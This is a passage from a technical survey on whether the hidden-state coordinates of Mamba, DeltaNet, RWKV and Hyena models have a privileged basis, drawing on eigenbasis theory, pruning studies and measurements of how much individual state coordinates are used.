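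The condition can also fail for a single transition matrix. For example, [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] has only one eigenvector direction, (1, 0), so no basis makes it diagonal. Rochau gives the example of a layer in H3, an earlier model. The layer's state matrix shifts every entry along by one place.

The theorem guarantees that a shared eigenbasis exists, but not that it is unique. Whether it is unique depends on the condition (λ′ᵢ − λⱼ)pᵢⱼ = 0, which must hold for every transition at once. Two state coordinates can mix only if their eigenvalues are equal for every input, so a single transition that gives them different eigenvalues is enough to separate them.

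The theorem also applies only to a basis that stays the same over time. Rochau shows that if the basis may change at every step according to the inputs so far, any model with invertible transitions can be rewritten so that its state changes only when the model writes something new. The new state is (AₜAₜ₋₁…A₀)⁻¹hₜ. All the decay moves into the writing and reading steps, which may then depend on the entire history. An ordinary weight matrix can't depend on the history, so this rewriting isn't an allowed change of basis.

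### Mamba-1: separate decays with shared writing and reading

Mamba-1 gives each inner channel its own state of N coordinates. For channel c and state coordinate n, the update is

hₜ[c, n] = exp(Δₜ[c]·a[c, n])·hₜ₋₁[c, n] + Δₜ[c]·Bₜ[n]·xₜ[c]

and the output of channel c is the sum of Cₜ[n]·hₜ[c, n] over n. The number a[c, n] is learned and negative, so the exponential is a decay between 0 and 1. The step size Δₜ[c] is positive and depends on the input. A large step makes the channel forget faster and gives the current token more weight.

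The transitions are all diagonal, so they commute. All channels share Bₜ and Cₜ, which links the channels' coordinates. If channels 1 and 2 used changes of basis P₁ and P₂, the new Bₜ would have to equal both P₁Bₜ and P₂Bₜ. When the values of Bₜ across inputs span the whole state space, this requires P₁ = P₂, so all channels must use the same change of basis.

Suppose channel 1 has decays of 0.9 and 0.9 for its two state coordinates, and channel 2 has decays of 0.9 and 0.5. If channel 1 were the only channel, the two coordinates could be mixed in any way, but the unequal decays in channel 2 rule out mixing them in either channel. In general, two state coordinates can mix only if their decay rates are equal in every channel. Mamba models have many channels, so exact ties across all of them are very unlikely.

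Because Mamba-1 shares B and C across channels, the index n also links coordinates in different channels. The third coordinate of every channel receives the same writing signal, Bₜ[3], and any reordering has to be the same in every channel. If each channel had its own B and C, each could be reordered independently, and their third coordinates would have no particular connection.

A diagonal state matrix does not fix the scale of a state coordinate. Linear projections compute Bₜ and Cₜ, so one can multiply the weights that produce Bₜ[n] by any positive or negative number and divide the weights that produce Cₜ[n] by the same number. This multiplies state coordinate n by that number in every channel but leaves the outputs unchanged. Comparing the raw sizes of two state coordinates therefore makes little sense without also considering how strongly C weights them.

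### Mamba-2: a scalar decay that fixes nothing

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads and gives each head a single decay αₜ for all of its state coordinates:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

The transition is αₜ times the identity, which every change of basis P leaves unchanged. Different heads can have different decays without restricting P, because each head's transition is still a multiple of the identity.

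*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* derives a formula in which a token at step j affects the output at step i through the product of the decays between them and the dot product of Cᵢ and Bⱼ. The formula shows the freedom to change basis, because applying any invertible P to B leaves these dot products unchanged if C changes to compensate, as with the keys and queries of an mLSTM.

But the state matrix isn't the only possible source of a privileged basis. Before B and C enter the recurrence, Mamba-2 applies a short convolution to them, which combines each coordinate with its own values at the previous few tokens. Each coordinate has separate convolution weights. Let bₜ be the output of the linear projection, and suppose for simplicity that the convolution covers two tokens:

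Bₜ = W₀bₜ + W₁bₜ₋₁

W₀ and W₁ are diagonal. To replace Bₜ with PBₜ, the projection could supply Mbₜ for some matrix M, and the convolution could switch to new diagonal matrices W′₀ and W′₁. This works only if

PW₀ = W′₀M and PW₁ = W′₁M

These equations are the same as those for squeeze-and-excitation blocks, with two token positions in place of two different pictures. Coordinates can mix only if their convolution weights are multiples of each other. For example, no rotation can mix a coordinate that uses the weights (1, 0.5) with one that uses (1, −0.5). The convolution therefore restricts P to reorderings and rescalings unless some coordinates have proportional weights.

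In the reference implementation of Mamba-2, a SiLU follows the convolution and restricts P further. Like the tanh in an LSTM, it rules out mixtures and changes of size. Unlike tanh, it also rules out sign flips, because SiLU(−z) is not −SiLU(z), so P can only reorder the coordinates.

Mamba-2's state has a more strictly privileged basis than Mamba-1's, whose coordinates can also be rescaled. This basis comes from the convolution and activation function applied to the linear projections that produce B and C, and the decay contributes nothing to it. If Mamba-2 used those projections directly as B and C, its state would allow every invertible change of basis.

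### Mamba-3: pairs that rotate

Mamba-3 keeps one decay per head but also rotates the state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give an update equivalent to

hₜ = αₜRₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜRₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

where αₜ, βₜ and γₜ are single numbers. The middle term writes the previous token's input a second time, rotated along with the old state. The matrix Rₜ divides the state coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by its own angle, which depends on the input. Rotations of one plane commute, because rotating by 30 degrees and then 50 gives the same result as rotating by 50 and then 30. Rotations of separate planes don't affect each other. All of Mamba-3's transitions therefore commute, and they share an eigenbasis over the complex numbers.

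In real coordinates, the transitions fix the pairs but not the axes within a pair. If two pairs rotate by different angles for some input, no allowed change of basis can mix them. Within one pair, however, any rotation or uniform scaling commutes with Rₜ. A rotated copy of the model could store a pair's state (1, 0) as (0.71, 0.71), and no later rotation of the pair would reveal the difference. The transitions alone therefore give no reason to interpret any unit smaller than a pair of coordinates.

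The way Mamba-3 computes B and C might further restrict the choice of basis. Instead of a convolution, Mamba-3 applies an RMSNorm to each of them, then adds a learned bias for every coordinate in every head. The biases add no restriction, because a bias b can become Pb in the new basis.

The effect of the normalisation depends on whether it has a separate learned gain for each coordinate. An RMSNorm without gains puts B on a sphere, and P must map this sphere onto itself. This constraint rules out rescaling but still allows each pair to rotate, so individual coordinates remain arbitrary.

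If the two gains in a pair differ, they rule out most of these rotations, for the same reason as the gains on Gemma-2's normalised block outputs. Only quarter turns and reflections remain possible, and these swap the coordinates or change their signs. The gains can't be folded away, because a rotation follows them, as it does for the queries and keys in Qwen3. The normalisation therefore privileges single coordinates of Mamba-3 when the gains are unequal. Uniform rescaling of a pair becomes possible again, because the gains of B can grow while those of C shrink.

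The implementation further complicates reading these coordinates from a running model. *Mamba-3 Part 2* explains that rotating the whole state at every step would have required new low-level code, so the implementation rotates B and C by the accumulated angle instead. Suppose a pair starts at (1, 0), its decay is 1, and two tokens each rotate it by 90 degrees. In the equation, the pair ends at (−1, 0). In the program's memory, it is still (1, 0), and the vector that reads it has rotated instead. Each pair has the same length in both the equation and memory, but its individual coordinates can differ.

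In the program's version, the transition is again a number times the identity. The accumulated rotations in B and C still tie Mamba-3's state to the same pairs, but someone who looked only at the transition would conclude that the state has no preferred basis. Rochau therefore classifies the equations a model is written in, and puts the two versions of Mamba-3 in different classes even though their outputs are identical.

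### DeltaNet and RWKV-7: no shared eigenbasis

DeltaNet is a recurrent model whose memory stores values under keys, as an mLSTM does. Before it writes a new value, it removes some or all of what the memory already holds under that key. Its transition is

Aₜ = I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, kₜ is a key of length 1 and βₜ sets how much to remove. Each transition has a full set of eigenvectors: the key itself, and all the directions at right angles to it. But the key changes with every token, and the eigenvectors change with it.

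Two such transitions commute only if their keys are parallel or at right angles, or if one of them removes nothing. For example, let β = 1, the keys be (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the starting state be (1, 0). The first key's transition turns the state into (0, 0), and the second leaves it there. In the opposite order, the state becomes (0.5, −0.5) and then (0, −0.5). Because these transitions don't commute, Rochau's theorem implies that no fixed basis can make both diagonal.

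Even without a shared eigenbasis, DeltaNet restricts which changes of basis are allowed. If a matrix P acts on the state, the removal term becomes (Pk)(P⁻ᵀk)ᵀ, where P⁻ᵀ is the transpose of P⁻¹. DeltaNet needs this term to be the outer product of one key with itself, which holds only if P is a rotation or reflection. The recurrence therefore treats all directions alike, much as a transformer's residual stream does once its gains are folded. DeltaNet computes its keys with a short convolution, which can restrict these rotations, as it does in Mamba-2.

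RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, subtracts a similar term from a diagonal matrix with a separate decay for each coordinate, instead of from the identity. Its transition matrices generally don't commute, so they have no shared eigenbasis. But its stored coordinates are still privileged, because rotating them would add off-diagonal entries to the decay matrix, and the subtracted term generally can't cancel those entries. A network can therefore have a privileged stored basis that isn't an eigenbasis of its dynamics.

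Rochau notes that these results hold for typical weights. For example, if a DeltaNet layer's keys all lay on one line, its transitions would commute.

### What commuting transitions cost

The product of commuting transitions doesn't depend on their order. This is a drawback for tasks in which order matters, such as following a ball under one of three cups. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3. Doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to cup 2.

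A model with commuting transitions is not blind to order, because it also writes to its state, and a token that came earlier has had more time to decay. But writing isn't enough to follow the cups indefinitely. Suppose a single layer had exactly one state for each of the six possible arrangements of the cups, and each swap updated the state by h → Λh + b, where Λ and b depend only on the current token. A swap moves the six states onto one another, so it leaves their average m unchanged. Measured from m, the update is then just

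h − m → Λ(h − m)

and the written vector b has disappeared. If the matrices Λ commute, two swaps lead to the same state in either order. Since the two orders give different arrangements, no such layer can exist.

A model might avoid this limitation by using several layers or more than one state for each arrangement, although numerical precision eventually limits the second approach. Rochau cites earlier work that proves related limits, including one for tracking such systems with finite precision. He also points out that non-commuting transitions give no advantage in principle if writing and reading can depend on the whole history. The limitation therefore applies to models that compute Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token or a few recent ones, as practical models do.

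DeltaNet's transitions can perform the swaps. With β = 2 and the key (1, −1, 0)/√2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ exchanges the first two coordinates and leaves the third alone. A similar key exchanges the second and third. DeltaNet can keep track of the ball because its transitions need not commute, which is also why they lack a shared eigenbasis.

The Mamba models' best-known failure is on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-2 can't compute parity reliably because its decays lie between 0 and 1, while the simplest solution is to flip the state whenever a 1 arrives. Multiplying by −1 would flip it, as would rotating a pair of coordinates by 180 degrees, which Mamba-3 can learn to do. Commuting transitions don't cause this failure, since parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs.

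*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) measured the effect of these rotations. The table gives scaled accuracy in per cent for parity and for addition modulo 3, another task in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

| Model | Parity | Modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation angles | 4.05 | 0.85 |
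| Paired coordinates without oscillation (overdamped) | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 |

The rotations help only if their angles depend on the input. Coupling the coordinates in pairs isn't enough, since the overdamped variant also does that without the same benefit. Mamba-3 therefore does much better on these tasks while keeping its shared eigenbasis. The results don't show how well it would follow the cups.

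Commuting transitions seem to lower scores only slightly on ordinary language benchmarks. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, including Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with an added decay. The best Mamba-3 variant scored 1.9 percentage points above Mamba-2 and 1.8 above Gated DeltaNet, so Gated DeltaNet led Mamba-2 by only about 0.1 points. Even the basic Mamba-3 scored 0.6 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. However, these models differ in more than their transitions, and the benchmarks may contain few problems that require tracking a long series of order-dependent changes.

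### How far a diagonal state is canonical

A diagonal state is canonical if what the model computes, rather than the programmer's choices, determines its coordinates. Whether a diagonal state meets this condition depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

A diagonal state matrix can fix the coordinates of the hidden state only if the model's transitions share an eigenbasis. DSS, S4D and Mamba-1 have a shared eigenbasis by construction. Mamba-3 has one only over the complex numbers, so its transitions determine pairs of coordinates. Mamba-2 has one trivially, since every basis is an eigenbasis of its transitions. DeltaNet generally has none.

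The decays must also differ by enough to affect the outputs. If two coordinates have decays of 0.90 and 0.89, a 45-degree rotation turns the state matrix into [[0.895, 0.005], [0.005, 0.895]], and deleting the off-diagonal entries gives a diagonal model that is almost the same. After ten steps, the original coordinates decay to 0.349 and 0.312 of their starting values, while both coordinates of the approximate model decay to 0.330. The original decays are algebraically distinct, but over short spans the outputs hardly depend on which basis the model uses. In Mamba-1, other channels may separate the two coordinates more clearly.

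Each coordinate must also affect the output. If C = (1, 0) in the two-coordinate example, nothing reads the second coordinate, so its decay could change from 0.5 to 0.3 without affecting the output. The same is true if nothing writes to it. A trained model could contain nearly unused state coordinates, which its input-output function barely constrains.

Even when all of this holds, the diagonal form is not the only one the function determines. Liang and Song describe each rotating pair in Mamba-3 as a damped spring, with one coordinate for its position and another for its velocity. For fixed decay and rotation, these coordinates differ from those of the diagonal form, but they follow from the dynamics just as the eigenvectors do. Convenience is still a good reason to prefer the diagonal form, because its coordinates evolve independently, which simplifies computation and analysis.

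With these qualifications, the state coordinates of a trained Mamba-1 model are unique up to order and scale. Another model trained on the same data could learn different decays, and there would be no algebraic way to match its coordinates to those of the first.

Canonical coordinates also need not be meaningful. The decay sets how long a coordinate retains its input, but doesn't determine which features that input represents. In Mamba-1, state coordinate n of a channel holds a fading sum of Bₜ[n]·xₜ[c], and both factors can respond to several unrelated properties of the text. Two features that are needed for equally long could share a coordinate. A single feature could also be spread over several coordinates if it must be retained strongly for a few tokens and faintly for many more. The kernel in the first example, 0.9ᵏ + 0.5ᵏ, spreads the memory of one input over two canonical coordinates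 in this way.

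## What individual state coordinates do in trained Mamba models

In Mamba-1, the decays fix the state coordinates up to order and scale, but they don't determine what a trained model uses each coordinate for. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the output and found that the most important coordinates change with the text. Other researchers have tried to read the contents of the state, mostly without examining individual coordinates.

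### Dividing a channel's output among its coordinates

Each inner channel of the released Mamba-1 models has a state with 16 coordinates. For one channel, the output at step t is

yₜ = gₜ(Cₜ[1]hₜ[1] + … + Cₜ[16]hₜ[16] + Dxₜ)

where gₜ is an output gate and D is a learned number that lets the current input xₜ bypass the state. Coordinate n therefore contributes

mₜ[n] = gₜCₜ[n]hₜ[n]

and the 16 contributions plus the bypass add up exactly to the output. Rescaling a coordinate leaves its contribution unchanged, so contributions are comparable between coordinates, whereas raw state values are not.

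Dropping a set of coordinates changes the output at each step by the sum of their contributions. Squaring that sum and adding up over a passage gives

squared error = sum of G[i, j] over all dropped i and j, where G[i, j] = Σₜ mₜ[i]mₜ[j]

The energy of coordinate i is G[i, i], the sum of its squared contributions. For two different coordinates i and j, G[i, j] is the inner product of their contributions, which is negative if the contributions tend to cancel.

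Suppose a channel has three coordinates, no bypass, and the following contributions over two tokens.

| Coordinate | First token | Second token | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | |

The inner product of coordinates 1 and 2 is 2 × (−2) + 2 × (−1) = −6. They mostly cancel, so dropping both and keeping only coordinate 3 gives a squared error of 8 + 5 + 2 × (−6) = 1. Keeping only coordinate 1, which has the most energy, gives 5 + 1 + 2 × (−2) = 2. The best single coordinate to keep is therefore coordinate 3, which has the least energy.

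With 16 coordinates, G contains 136 distinct numbers per channel and passage, which give the error from dropping any of the 65,536 possible subsets. Bhattacharya checked the formula against actually dropping coordinates in 4,464 configurations, and the typical difference was about one part in a million. The formula covers only one layer's output. Later layers process the changed output, so the effect on the model's predictions has to be measured separately.

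A rotated state also gives an exact sum of this kind, so the exactness doesn't show that the stored coordinates are special. The diagonal state matrix, however, keeps the stored coordinates independent of each other. Leaving a coordinate's contribution out of the output has the same effect on the channel as deleting the coordinate from memory, because it never feeds into any other coordinate. After a rotation, coordinates would feed into each other, so deleting one would also change the others.

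### How many coordinates carry the output

Bhattacharya studied five Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models. The study used 96 passages of 1,024 tokens each, divided equally among English prose, code and technical writing.

To count the coordinates in use, he took each channel's energies e₁, e₂ and so on, and computed the participation ratio:

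(e₁ + e₂ + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if one coordinate has all the energy and 16 if all 16 have the same amount. For the energies 8, 5 and 1 above, it is 196/90, or about 2.2. In the Mamba-1 models and Falcon-Mamba, the ratio was about two in the first and last layers and rose to between five and eight in the middle layers. Most channels therefore seem to use well under half of their memory at any one time. But the ratio doesn't account for cancellation, so two coordinates can both be counted even if together they contribute almost nothing.

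### The important coordinates change with the text

A coordinate that matters in one passage may matter little in the next. To measure this, Bhattacharya kept half of each channel's coordinates, chosen in two ways. The fixed set contained the coordinates with the most energy on average over a separate group of passages. The per-passage set was chosen anew for each passage from the energies in it. He then divided the per-passage set's error by the fixed set's error, so a ratio of 1 would mean that choosing anew brings no benefit.

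In the most affected layer of each model, the ratio is between 0.44 and 0.57, so the error with the fixed set is about twice as large. In the smaller Mamba-1 models, the affected layers form a single band somewhat past the middle of the network, and the ratio is close to 1 in the last layers. In Mamba-2, the effect appears throughout the network.

Choosing coordinates afresh for each passage would lower the error somewhat even if the differences between passages were only noise, because it uses the same passage to choose the coordinates and to measure the error. Bhattacharya therefore also compared the chosen sets of coordinates. In all 368 layers of the eight models, the sets differed more between kinds of text than within one kind, but only by a factor of 1.15 to 1.32. In a pilot, the factor was 1.28, below the threshold of 1.5 he had set in advance, and he treats this comparison only as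 supporting evidence.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on the cause, in which Bhattacharya held three quantities in a Mamba layer at their average values, one at a time, and recomputed the layer's contributions. All three depend on the current token: Bₜ, which writes to the state; Cₜ, which reads from it; and the step size Δₜ. The table gives the median ratio over the affected band of layers in Mamba-1 and over all layers in Mamba-2.

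| Quantity held at its average | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Bₜ (writing) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cₜ (reading) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δₜ (step size) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With Bₜ frozen, a fixed set does almost as well as a fresh choice, so the changes come mainly from what the model writes to the state. Freezing Cₜ removes part of the effect, and freezing Δₜ removes almost none. When Bhattacharya froze both Cₜ and Δₜ, the ratio was 0.87, so varying Bₜ alone reproduces much of the effect. Freezing Bₜ also changes the layer's total output energy, but correcting for that moved the ratio only from 0.964 to 0.968.

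All 16 coordinates of a channel share one step size, Δₜ, which can favour some of them over others only through their different decays, whereas Bₜ has a separate entry for each coordinate. This makes the result for Δₜ less surprising than it first seems, although researchers usually credit the step size with Mamba's ability to select what it remembers.

The changes are also concentrated in coordinates that decay slowly. Bhattacharya scored each coordinate on a scale from 0 (always or never in the important set) to 1 (in the set half the time). The slowest tenth scored 0.78, compared with about 0.28 for fast coordinates. A fast coordinate holds only the last token or two, while a slow one accumulates input over the passage, and that input differs between passages.

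### Keeping one fixed set of coordinates

Methods for shrinking the state usually choose one set of coordinates and keep it for every input. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, developed such a method, called LAST, for S4D and a related model, S5. The decays, B and C in these models don't depend on the input, so one can score a coordinate from the weights alone:

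score = ‖C‖²‖B‖² / (1 − |λ|)²

Here λ is the coordinate's decay, and ‖B‖ and ‖C‖ are the lengths of its writing and reading weights. The score is the square of the largest factor by which the coordinate can amplify a signal. With B and C equal to 1, a constant input of 1 builds up to 10 in a coordinate with a decay of 0.9 and to 2 in one with a decay of 0.5, so the two coordinates score 100 and 4.

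LAST adjusts these scores for differences between layers and removes the coordinates with the lowest scores. In S5, it removed 33% of the state coordinates on average over ten tasks, and accuracy fell by 0.52 percentage points without retraining. A trained state can therefore contain many coordinates that contribute little to accuracy, though the share that could be removed ranged from none on one task to 60% on a text task. LAST tended to first remove coordinates that decay quickly or oscillate at high frequency.

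All coordinates in a Mamba-2 head share one decay, so a decay-based score can't rank them. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) instead runs sample text through the model and multiplies each coordinate's squared state value by its squared entry of C. This product is the coordinate's energy, ignoring the output gate. On a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the lowest-scoring half of the coordinates raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23. Removing a random half raised it to 17.77, and removing the half with the smallest weights raised it to 29.34.

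The poor result for weight size is consistent with the finding that, across the model's 6,144 state coordinates, those with large weights were not generally the most active. Scoring by the product of state values and C worked best. State values alone gave a perplexity of 14.56, and C alone gave 16.16. However, the results of random removal depend heavily on which coordinates are drawn. On a model with 780 million parameters, random removal gave a perplexity of 5,197, far worse than on the next smaller or next larger model.

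Bhattacharya tested how much a fixed set loses in comparison with one that changes. The table gives perplexity with half the state coordinates removed.

| Model | Fixed set, by energy | Full state, for comparison | Set chosen from the scored passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 14.16 | 12.38 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 7.43 | 6.82 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.82 | 4.48 | 4.44 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 13.58 | 12.30 | 11.00 |
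| Mamba-2 780M | 8.53 | 8.07 | 7.33 |

Bhattacharya warns against reading the last column as evidence that removing half the state improves the models, because the selector uses the whole passage, including words the model has yet to predict. A model could not use such a selector to generate text. When he chose the coordinates from the first half of each passage and scored only the second half, the benefit over a fixed set shrank to 25% of its former size in Mamba-1 130M and 18% in the 790-million-parameter model, and neither model matched its full-state performance. Using one set for prose, one for code and one for technical text recovered only 2% to 6% of the original benefit. The important coordinates thus change within a passage, over a few hundred tokens, as well as between kinds of text.

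The choice between fixed rankings mattered less on Mamba-2. The released GHOST code gave perplexities of 13.98 and 8.77 on the two Mamba-2 models, slightly worse than the plain energy ranking. Recalibrating it on Bhattacharya's own texts hardly helped. His adaptation of LAST did much worse on Mamba-1 130M, with a perplexity of 25.78. That comparison is less fair, because Gwak and colleagues designed LAST for models whose weights don't vary with the input, and Bhattacharya had to replace its score.

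The drop in accuracy from using a fixed set also depends on the task. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the 790-million-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63% to 41%. On two question-answering tasks that need little long-range memory, removing half the state had almost no effect.

### Reading what the state contains

None of these measurements shows what a coordinate stores. To study this, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained small single-layer models on a task where it is known what the model should remember. The model reads pairs such as "A 6, B 3, C 7", later sees one of the keys again, and must produce the matching value. The models included a simplified version without decay, gates or activation functions.

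An ideal solution would use one state coordinate for every token in the vocabulary, and its memory would be a readable table with a 1 wherever a key and a value belong together. The trained models had far fewer coordinates than tokens, and their raw state looked random. Koren and colleagues recovered the table by multiplying the state on both sides by matrices, computed from the model's own weights, that map its rows and columns back to the vocabulary.

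The state was unreadable because it was compressed and because its basis was arbitrary. In a model with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, half of them possible keys, and 32 state coordinates, 512 keys share those coordinates, so most keys have to overlap, as in superposition. With 16 pairs to remember and an embedding of 32 dimensions, Koren and colleagues' formula predicts about 81% accuracy for this model. Without decay, nothing in the simplified model ties the state to particular axes, so training need not produce readable ones. Koren and colleagues recognised this problem and based their tests on products of weight matrices that stay the same when the basis rotates.

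The separate decays in a full Mamba-1 model remove the second reason but not the first. Koren and colleagues found that full models follow a similar law relating memory size to recall. This suggests that they compress in a similar way, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tried to read sentence properties from the final state of a pretrained Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters. A small classifier trained on the state to recognise grammatical sentences assigned all 1,043 test sentences to the same class. Classifiers trained on the layer's output did better, though not well. Wagh and Singh conclude that the state vectors of different sentences point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999.

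This is weak evidence about single coordinates, because the researchers averaged each channel's 16 coordinates before training the classifier. Flipping the signs of eight coordinates, and of the weights that write and read them, would completely change the average without changing the model's output. A classifier trained on the averaged state still recognised the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy. Bhattacharya kept the coordinates separate and used their energies to distinguish prose, code and technical text with 99.7% accuracy, although these kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

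Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for content. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained them on the memory matrices of several recurrent models, mainly those of a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B. At each token, such a layer writes the outer product of a key and a value, which usually changes many coordinates at once. Young gave each learned feature the same outer-product form so that it could replace one of the model's own writes.

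Some of the features had recognisable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numbers in a list, or pieces of a name the text had just introduced. Replacing a write with the active feature disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write in 92.4% of cases. Replacing it with a random matrix with the same coefficient usually disturbed them more than deletion did. On Mamba-2, the features disturbed predictions less than deletion in 88.1% of cases, but they resembled the model's own writes much less closely. Under 1% of features reappeared almost unchanged when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so they aren't a fixed list of what the memory contains. Young also didn't compare the features with single coordinates, so they provide little evidence about the stored axes.

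*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) examines which information the state loses, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) scores the influence of input tokens. Neither paper analyzes individual state coordinates.

### Stored coordinates and other directions

None of these studies compares Mamba's state coordinates with random directions in the same state. The random baselines of Bhattacharya and of Menezes and Kyrillidis remove randomly chosen coordinates, so they have the same limitation as the random sets of units in the LSTM studies.

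The nearest comparison involves a different architecture, Gated DeltaNet. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) compressed the memory of one such model to a quarter of its size. The full model scored 70.51% on a four-choice recall test. The compressed model scored 60.35% when it kept the directions along which its keys varied most, and 33.20% when it kept selected coordinates. But the first method also let some heads keep more directions than others and corrected for weakened writes. Each of these changes raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so the choice of directions may explain only part of the gap. Directions fitted to the data should also beat the stored axes even if those axes are better than random ones.

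The missing test would be simple to run on Mamba-1. One could bring the coordinates of each channel's state to a common scale, rotate the state at random, recompute the 16 contributions, and see whether the participation ratio rises. The rescaling is needed because the coordinates' sizes are arbitrary and a rotation mixes large coordinates with small ones. If the ratio stayed at about two in the outer layers, the small number of active coordinates would be a property of the whole state, not of the axes it is stored in.

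Even a clear advantage for the stored axes would not show what each coordinate represents. Bhattacharya's method assigns each coordinate a timescale and an exact share of the output, but the shifts in importance it reveals have two possible explanations. A coordinate might always represent the same thing, such as an open bracket in code, and matter only when that thing occurs, or it might hold one kind of information in code and another in prose. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding which words update a coordinate, then changing its value and checking which predictions go wrong, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the number units of an LSTM.

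## Channels in Mamba, Hyena and RWKV

The 16 state coordinates that Bhattacharya measured are all in one inner channel of Mamba. A layer has thousands of these channels, and each is itself a coordinate of a longer vector. Mamba, Hyena and RWKV are alternatives to the transformer's attention. Their filters, recurrences and gates combine information from different tokens separately for each channel, while dense matrices mix the channels within each token.

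### Filtering one channel at a time

A filter computes a channel's new value from its values at the current and earlier tokens. If the weights are 0.5 for the current token and 0.25 for the previous one, a channel with the values 1 now and 2 before gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. A depthwise convolution gives every channel its own filter and never combines two channels. For the whole vector, it is

yₜ = K₀xₜ + K₁xₜ₋₁ + K₂xₜ₋₂ + …

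where every K is a diagonal matrix. As with the short convolution on B and C in Mamba-2, neighbouring matrices can absorb a mixture of two channels only if one filter is a multiple of the other.

S4D's diagonal state space is a very long filter of this kind. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) describes such a layer as D independent copies of itself, one for each of its D channels. Mamba also runs the recurrence on each channel separately, but it computes the step sizes, B and C from all the channels together. Other channels therefore influence how much a channel retains, but their contents don't enter its state.

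### One token through four blocks

An S4D block normalises the residual stream, filters each channel, applies an activation function and then multiplies by a dense matrix, usually followed by a gate. The filters therefore act on model channels, the coordinates of the stream itself. Rotating the stream would give each filter a mixture of the old channels, which no choice of filters could separate before the activation function. The block's weights can compensate for at most reordered channels and flipped signs.

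Hyena starts with dense matrices. *Hyena Hierarchy* builds the operator from long filters that alternate with gates, as *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) sets out, and *Zoology* (2023) gives it as a loop that handles each channel separately. In the common version, three dense matrices, each followed by a short depthwise convolution, produce the vectors q, k and v. The block then computes

q ⊙ (K ∗ (k ⊙ v))

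where ∗ applies each channel's long filter, and a last dense matrix returns the result to the stream. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) notes that the formula has room for an activation function, but Hyena uses the identity there. The gates and filters still tie the inner channels to their axes, and leave only reorderings and rescalings.

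Even reordering Hyena's channels can change the function it computes. Each long filter is the product of a learned function of distance and a fixed exponential window. The windows' decay rates are evenly spaced across the channels before training, so a channel's position in the list gives it a timescale. Swapping two channels preserves the function only if their decay rates move with them, because the learned part of the filter generally can't compensate exactly for a different window.

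Mamba also begins with a dense matrix, which widens the stream. According to an introduction by Danielle and Paulo, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 has 2,560 model channels and 5,120 inner channels. Suppose the short filter of one inner channel has just produced the value 1, as above, which SiLU turns into 0.73. For simplicity, assume the channel has no bypass and only one state coordinate, which holds 0.40. If the old state is multiplied by 0.9 and the writing weight is 0.5, the new state is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.73. With a reading weight of 1 and a gate of 1.76, the channel outputs 1.28. The output matrix multiplies this number by one of its columns and adds the result to the stream, where the channel's content first mixes with that of other channels.

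RWKV has changed considerably between versions. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes version 4, whose layers contain two blocks. The time-mixing block first blends each model channel with its own value at the previous token (token shift). With a weight of 0.75 on the current token, the values 1 now and 3 before become 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Three dense matrices turn such blended vectors into keys, values and a gate. Each inner channel then takes a weighted average of its values so far, in which older tokens count for less according to the channel's own learned decay. Suppose the decay halves a token's weight at each step, the keys are equal, and the current token gets no extra weight. Three tokens with the values 4, 1 and 2 then have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, because the token just before the current one has not yet decayed. The average is (2 + 1 + 2)/2.5 = 2. A sigmoid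 gate scales this average, and a dense matrix returns the result to the stream.

The second block, channel mixing, applies another token shift, a dense matrix, a squared ReLU and a second dense matrix. Its gate comes after the second matrix, directly before the block adds its output to the stream.

The table lists the steps that treat each channel separately, leaving aside normalisation.

| Block | On model channels | On inner channels |
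|---|---|---|
| S4D | Long filter and activation function; gate after the matrix | None |
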